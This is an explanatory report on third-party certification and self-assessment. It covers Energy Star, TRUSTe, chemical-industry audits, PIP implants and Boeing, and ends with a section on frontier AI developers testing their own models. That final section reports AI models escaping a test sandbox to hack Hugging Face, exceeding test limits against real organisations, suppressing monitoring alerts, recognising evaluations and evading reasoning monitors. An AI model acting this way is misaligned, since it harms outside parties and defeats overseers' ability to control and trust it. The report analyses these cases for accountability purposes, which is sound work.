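A few researchers have measured cheating directly by applying for labels with invented products, comparing certified companies with others, or repeating inspectors' measurements. Some labels were easy to get with false information, and one label was more common among untrustworthy companies than honest ones. Outside inspectors did little good when the companies chose and paid them and nobody repeated their work. Most of this research covers energy use, websites and pollution, not the safety of consumer products. These studies isolate causes better than recall totals do, but only the study of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat was a randomised experiment.

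### Invented products and the Energy Star label

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than their competitors. By 2009 it covered more than 40,000 models. For most kinds of product, manufacturers reported their own energy figures and officials did not verify them.

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a covert test of this system. Investigators set up four fake manufacturers with little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, then applied for the label on 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

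One certified product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Its energy figures were plausible, and officials told the investigators that probably nobody had read the description. Another was a "room air cleaner" whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. A computer monitor received approval within 30 minutes.

Only four of the 20 products needed outside verification. Officials rejected a fan after checking with the testing organisation named on the application, which had never tested it. They rejected a light bulb for a similar reason. But they approved the air cleaner because they accepted an emailed assurance that it met a laboratory's safety standard and never asked the laboratory. They did not answer the application for the fourth product, a string of lights. Requiring an outside test therefore helped only when somebody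 checked that the test had taken place.

The label attracted interest even in the fake firms, two of which received purchase requests from real businesses that had found them on Energy Star's website. Officials hoped that the threat of prosecution would deter false statements, but some application forms did not mention the law against them, and others cited the wrong part of the legal code.

GAO's 75% result shows how easily a determined liar could get the Energy Star label, not what share of labeled products were fraudulent. Most real manufacturers have more to lose than a fake company with a rented mailbox, and their competitors sometimes test their products. After competitors complained about LG's refrigerators, for example, the Department of Energy ordered the company to remove the label from some of them. GAO did not test the government's own checks on products already on sale, but these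 were sparse. According to EPA's *Integrity Report 2007*, the agency had tested 172 models by then.

Since 2011, every Energy Star product has needed third-party certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*. A manufacturer can still use its own laboratory if it takes part in a witnessed or supervised testing programme, as Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* explains. Certifiers must also re-test some products every year. EPA can nominate up to half of these, and the certifiers choose the rest at random.

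EPA's *2023 Summary* (2024) reports that certifiers re-tested 1,218 models in 2023, which led to 74 disqualifications and a compliance rate of 94%. This rate is encouraging, particularly if EPA nominates products it has doubts about for re-testing. But no comparable figure exists from before 2011, so we can't tell from this one how much the new system improved compliance. The certifiers that approve products for the label also run the re-tests, which gives them some reason not to find failures. Repeating the covert test would show more directly whether the label has become harder to get by lying.

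### Why untrustworthy websites bought a trust seal

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' self-assessments. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than others.

The study covered about half a million popular websites and used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave a different email address to each sign-up form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

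| Websites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman shows that a seal should raise a visitor's trust in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had this seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it.

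Adverse selection can explain this. A famous online shop gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, but a site that sells its visitors' email addresses may gain a lot, because visitors would otherwise hesitate to enter them. If both pay the same fee and fill in similar forms, the second site has more reason to apply.

TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict, since it earned a fee for each site it certified and nothing for those it turned away. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any site to change its practices as a result. It revoked only two certifications in its first ten years.

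The seal seems to have become less reliable as more sites adopted it. None of the 28 sites that had it in January 1998 were rated untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 that had it in January 2006. The early members may have given the seal a good reputation, which less trustworthy sites later paid to benefit from. But the comparison applies recent ratings to old membership lists, so it may misjudge sites that had changed since then.

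BBBOnLine, a rival seal program, examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. Its advantage over uncertified sites could be due to chance, and it disappeared when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. TRUSTe's sites did worse than uncertified ones even in that narrower comparison. BBBOnLine's checks were also slow, and it had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the scheme to new applicants.

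TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims are consistent with the results, because a certifier can turn away some bad sites and still attract a disproportionate number of them.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor's tests did not match TRUSTe's rules. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking those rules, so a bad rating did not prove it had cheated to get the seal. But many visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of honesty. The result also depends on only 50 untrustworthy sites, and Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

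In November 2014, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck certified sites every year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The case supports Edelman's criticism of weak enforcement, although the FTC did not claim that the unchecked sites were dangerous. In 1999, the FTC had endorsed private seals as an alternative to broad regulation of online privacy.

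### The chemical industry's code

American chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1989. Public opinion had turned against the industry after several accidents, including one in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Companies in the main trade association had to follow more than 100 management practices and report on their own progress every year. The code required them to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, and the association had never expelled a company for breaking it.

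*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used government data on the toxic emissions of about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. It compared each plant's emissions with those expected for a plant of its size and type.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members in 1990. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to the rest of their sectors. But the difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test that allowed for permanent differences between companies. That test relied mainly on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it had little chance of detecting an effect.

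The study is therefore good evidence that the code did not speed up members' improvement, and weak evidence that the code slowed it down. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction without doing better than its competitors. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

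The code may have done more for the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up its system of self-regulation. The code may also have prevented some accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants and found that membership reduced accidents. A possible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and stops production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people living nearby.

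The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with nonmembers' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

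These results don't rule out a small improvement, which could be hard to detect. But the audits might have achieved little because the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress, and did not require its emissions to fall below a fixed level. A company with good procedures could therefore pass even if its results were poor. The FDA similarly found that it learned less about software companies from their written procedures than from data on their performance.

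The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 plants now undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without data for non-members, these figures do not show that the Responsible Care code or the audits caused the reduction.

### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

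Gujarat has required outside audits of its most polluting factories since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, whose report went to both the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could not check the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose their licences for false reports.

Factories often paid less for an audit than the required measurements cost. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

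Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it for two years. The other factories kept the old system. The experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
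- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some factories under the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, auditors there had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit. The engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, as this table shows:

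| System | Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | Engineers' particulate readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has a good reason to choose one in that range, because it shows that the factory complies without looking too good to be true. If the cluster came from factories aiming for that range to save money, the engineers should have found it too.

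Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory complied. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

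The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest factories seem to have made most of the pollution reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The regulator was willing to act on honest reports, which gave these factories a reason to clean up. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories.

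### Which parts of the experiment mattered

The experiment shows that the four changes worked together, but not how much each contributed, because the researchers did not have enough factories to test each one separately. A government that copied only the central fund, for example, could not count on an 80% fall in false reports.

The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence about its effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, when the bonus started. The factories are unlikely to have become dirtier at that moment, so the auditors were probably reporting more honestly. But the researchers did not randomly assign the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

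The evidence that the repeat visits helped is more tentative. Auditors under the old system became more accurate after engineers unexpectedly re-tested one of their factories, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

Nobody can separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and the higher fee. Duflo and colleagues argue that these measures depend on one another. An auditor whom a factory can't dismiss might still skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. Repeat visits might achieve little if factories can keep hiring auditors known for leniency. A factory can still offer a bribe when the fee is generous, but an auditor with a well-paid job and a real chance of getting caught has more to lose by taking it.

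The findings come from one Indian state, and most of the factories made textiles. Organic certifiers and toy laboratories also depend on fees from the companies they check, but they may lie less often than Gujarat's auditors did. A toy laboratory, for example, can lose its accreditation, and a retailer may repeat its tests. Still, Gujarat used outside auditors under both systems, and they reported much more honestly when they no longer depended on the factory for work and other people checked their readings.

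### When companies police themselves

Repeat checks can also affect whether companies keep their promises. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that had promised the EPA they would police themselves. One EPA policy can greatly reduce the penalty for a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violation.

In a 2010 study, Short and Toffel examined plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators inspected them and their competitors often, or if they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to keep them.

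The second finding is compatible with the first because frequent inspections and threats affect companies differently. A company that expects inspectors has a continuing reason to behave well, while one that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty may lose interest in keeping it once the threat has passed. The companies chose whether to make the promise, so the study can't fully separate the promise's effect from the character of the companies that made it.

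In a later study, published in 2011, Short and Toffel found that plants that reported their own violations improved, and that regulators then inspected them less. This leaves inspectors more time for worse plants. But cutting inspections too far could be risky, because the earlier study suggests that inspections helped make companies keep their promises. The FDA's plan to give trusted software companies lighter review carried a similar risk.

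### PIP: an outside certifier that never tested the implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, which need third-party certification in Europe. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved PIP's quality system. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants by the time French regulators stopped sales in 2010. A British review later found that PIP implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel caused serious long-term illness.

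TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 but always announced its visits. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The certifier never inspected the implants or PIP's business records. Those records might have exposed the fraud, because PIP bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. The same kind of comparison could have caught Randy Constant, the organic grain seller.

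French inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it was also a victim of PIP's fraud, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to investigate further only if there was evidence of a problem. A certifier could therefore meet every routine requirement and still miss a fraud on this scale. EU law now requires notified bodies to audit such manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

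### Boeing: the maker's employees acting for the regulator

Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty reading from a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the plane but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf.

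The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. But those at Boeing depended on the company for their salaries and careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced potential "undue pressure", according to congressional investigators.

The FAA also did not fully understand the plane's MCAS software. Early in development, MCAS could move part of the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and made the software work in more situations. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know the full extent of the change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines.

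An independent engineer who received the old description of MCAS could have missed the problem and approved the software in good faith, just as TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system without seeing the industrial silicone. To find the problem, a reviewer needed to examine the final version of the software and ask what would happen if its one sensor failed.

Congress kept the delegation system but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and the law prohibits manufacturers from interfering with their work. The agency had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX planes. When it partly restored that power in September 2025, it had Boeing and FAA inspectors issue the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA can therefore compare the faults its inspectors find with those Boeing's employees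 report.

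## How frontier AI developers vouch for their own safety

The companies that build frontier AI write their own safety standards, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has passed. California and the European Union now make them disclose much of this work, but neither requires them to get approval before releasing a model. Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic, the developer they have examined most closely, that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, but they have been much less satisfied with its evidence. Several serious failures in testing became known only because of someone outside the company.

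### From safety framework to release

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for, which thresholds matter, and what it will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Both cover biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research.

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document that describes the tests and their results. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover its models together, including some it has not released. The report for February to July 2026 is 186 pages long.

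The frameworks sometimes lead companies to withhold a model or pause its development. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could find exploitable flaws in nearly all major software, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development after internal tests put the model over the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 10 Aug–14 Aug 2026*. Both decisions followed the companies' own assessments and are the best evidence that self-assessment is more than a formality.

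### Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the company's two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 is the ability to help make known weapons, and CB-2 is the ability to help make new ones. Anthropic already treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. When it prepared to release the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it had to decide whether that model had reached CB-2.

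Anthropic gave people 16 hours to work on research problems with the model. One problem involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare-earth elements. These were presumably stand-ins for weapons research. Graders then marked the reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results:

- The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days.
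- Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without the model.
- No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often overestimated how new an idea was and misjudged which technical details mattered.

The first two results suggest that the model is a powerful research assistant, and the other two suggest that it still could not replace a rare expert. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that the company had not made clear what score would have led it to decide otherwise. He also doubted that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

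Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the model, both released on 9 November. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence behind the same decision for Mythos 5.1, pointed out that Anthropic relied heavily on tests that need human participants. Such tests are slow, and Anthropic released three major models in the ten weeks from 1 September. Automated tests are faster, but Anthropic had apparently not introduced a new one for CB-2 since May.

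Anthropic can also change the standard and the safeguards. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the company's thresholds for new weapons and for automated AI research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same month the company changed Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests. The filters had been stopping too many harmless questions, and Anthropic kept the blocks on riskier subjects such as virology. The change may well have been sensible, since false alarms obstruct medical research, but no law required an outsider to review it first.

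Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap and raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known weapons.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for providers of the most capable models.

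| Law | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What developers must report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | The developer, on topics that the law lists | The state attorney general, who can sue | A framework and a report on each new model, to the public; critical safety incidents, to the state within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The developer, on topics that the law lists | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general, who can sue | A framework, to the public; safety incidents, to the state within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
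| EU AI Act, in force for new general-purpose models since August 2025 | The EU sets broad duties and a Code of Practice adds detail; the developer writes its own framework | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | A framework, a report on each model and serious incidents, to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 mostly holds companies to their own statements. A large developer breaks the law if it ignores its published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. This gives the framework legal force, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

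The EU asks for more through its Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Companies that sign it agree to bring in outside evaluators for their riskiest models unless an exception applies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, although the AI Act still applies to it. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge how strictly it will enforce these rules.

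Congress has not replaced the state laws with a federal one. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to override state AI laws through a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). President Trump then issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but the order cannot repeal them.

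In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) was unsure whether a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would be better than no bill at all, because it would have overridden so much state law. By early December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a five-part proposal for what legislation should contain, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The federal government can still intervene through other laws. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. Fable 5 was available again by August.

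### How companies score against their promises

In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of them got zero.

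The researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a company with excellent security that told nobody about it would get a zero. The results are better evidence that outsiders cannot check the promises than that companies broke them.

Later that year, Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. Few frameworks set a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept or said when it would pause development. The study graded documents rather than behaviour, so a careful company could score poorly because its policy was badly written.

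Some promises have also become weaker. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine leading companies twice a year. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the institute found in its most recent index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. If a law enforces a company's own framework, the company can legally avoid a violation by removing the promise from that framework.

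### Disputes over whether a company broke its own rules

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the Midas Project argued that the framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Readers of the published framework had no way of knowing that OpenAI had meant this.

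Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has caused a similar argument. The company watches for signs that AI has doubled its pace of progress. In September, it said its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated on 5 November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

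Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later and decided that it had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz objected strongly. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, around the same time, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. These statements are consistent, since 1.9 is below the threshold of 2. But when plausible estimates range from below the threshold to well above it, the outcome depends on whose estimate is used, which in this case is Anthropic's.

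### What METR thought of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic has let METR review its safety claims several times in 2026. In February, the company argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence, mainly a survey of 16 staff, did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) later said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In a separate review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was low but found some of the supporting claims weak.

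The most important review so far concerned misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agrees with that rating as a best guess, but attributes the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. If this is right, the risk could rise as models improve, even if Anthropic's precautions stay the same.

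They also thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker.

This was a light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

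Preparing material for an outside reviewer can lead a developer to find problems it had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth, which the first search had missed because it left out some tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but Anthropic might not have done it if it had not been preparing files for METR.

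The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Ordinary users would therefore have been less likely to see this behaviour.

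### The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find answers to the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the breach to its own testing.

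SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not during tests designed to bring out that behaviour. KQED points out that other companies may have had similar failures and not disclosed them. By then, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed any.

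California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and put people at risk by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

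OpenAI says California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. In August, it slowed model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily (2026, *X-Risk Weekly — 17 Aug–21 Aug 2026*). The court has not yet ruled on California's allegations.

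California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, and those orders could matter more than the penalties.

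The case could affect how openly developers report failures. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is risky. But if the state wins because OpenAI disclosed too little, hiding incidents could become riskier than reporting them.

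Fifteen states were demanding answers from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI had already signed a binding agreement with California in 2025 that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report.

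### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside it. Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did, but without being programmed to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

System cards have reported for more than a year that models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations in one set of automated checks. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that it was being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than the previous version, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

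These figures probably understate the problem, because a model can detect a test even when its output doesn't mention one. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Good test results are hard to interpret when models may recognise that they are being tested. After the incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better in similar tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether training had improved the models or the models had recognised the test. Evaluators cannot tell from the test scores alone which explanation is right, and the explanations have very different implications for whether to release a model.

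Developers can make tests more realistic, look for signs of evaluation awareness inside the model, or monitor what it does in ordinary use. Monitoring is the most direct of these, but it happens when people are already relying on the model.

### Why developers keep the work in-house

Developers test their own models partly because of speed. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks cannot easily wait months for an outside laboratory to test each one. Its own staff can also test a model during training, before it is finished.

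The people who trained a model usually know best how to get the most out of it, and an outsider who gets less out of it may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for information. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made the evaluators more confident that their results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

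Companies also worry that a full account of a biology test could help someone build a weapon, and that details of their research methods could help competitors. xAI made a similar commercial argument when it sued California over a different law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data. It said the datasets were valuable "precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

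These are good reasons for developers to run their own tests, but weaker reasons to go without outside checks. An independent evaluator can work inside the company, bound by confidentiality, while a model is still in training.

### Proposals for independent auditors

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that by mid-October, Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over the risk analysis they publish. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says OpenAI now has "somewhat embedded evaluators" too.

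*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Some METR employees also have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of those people. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest, but Gyges is right that it lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, whom the bank cannot dismiss.

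METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising for misalignment than a check on one model at release. The Hugging Face break-in supports this view because one of the models involved had not been released, so a check at release would have come too late.

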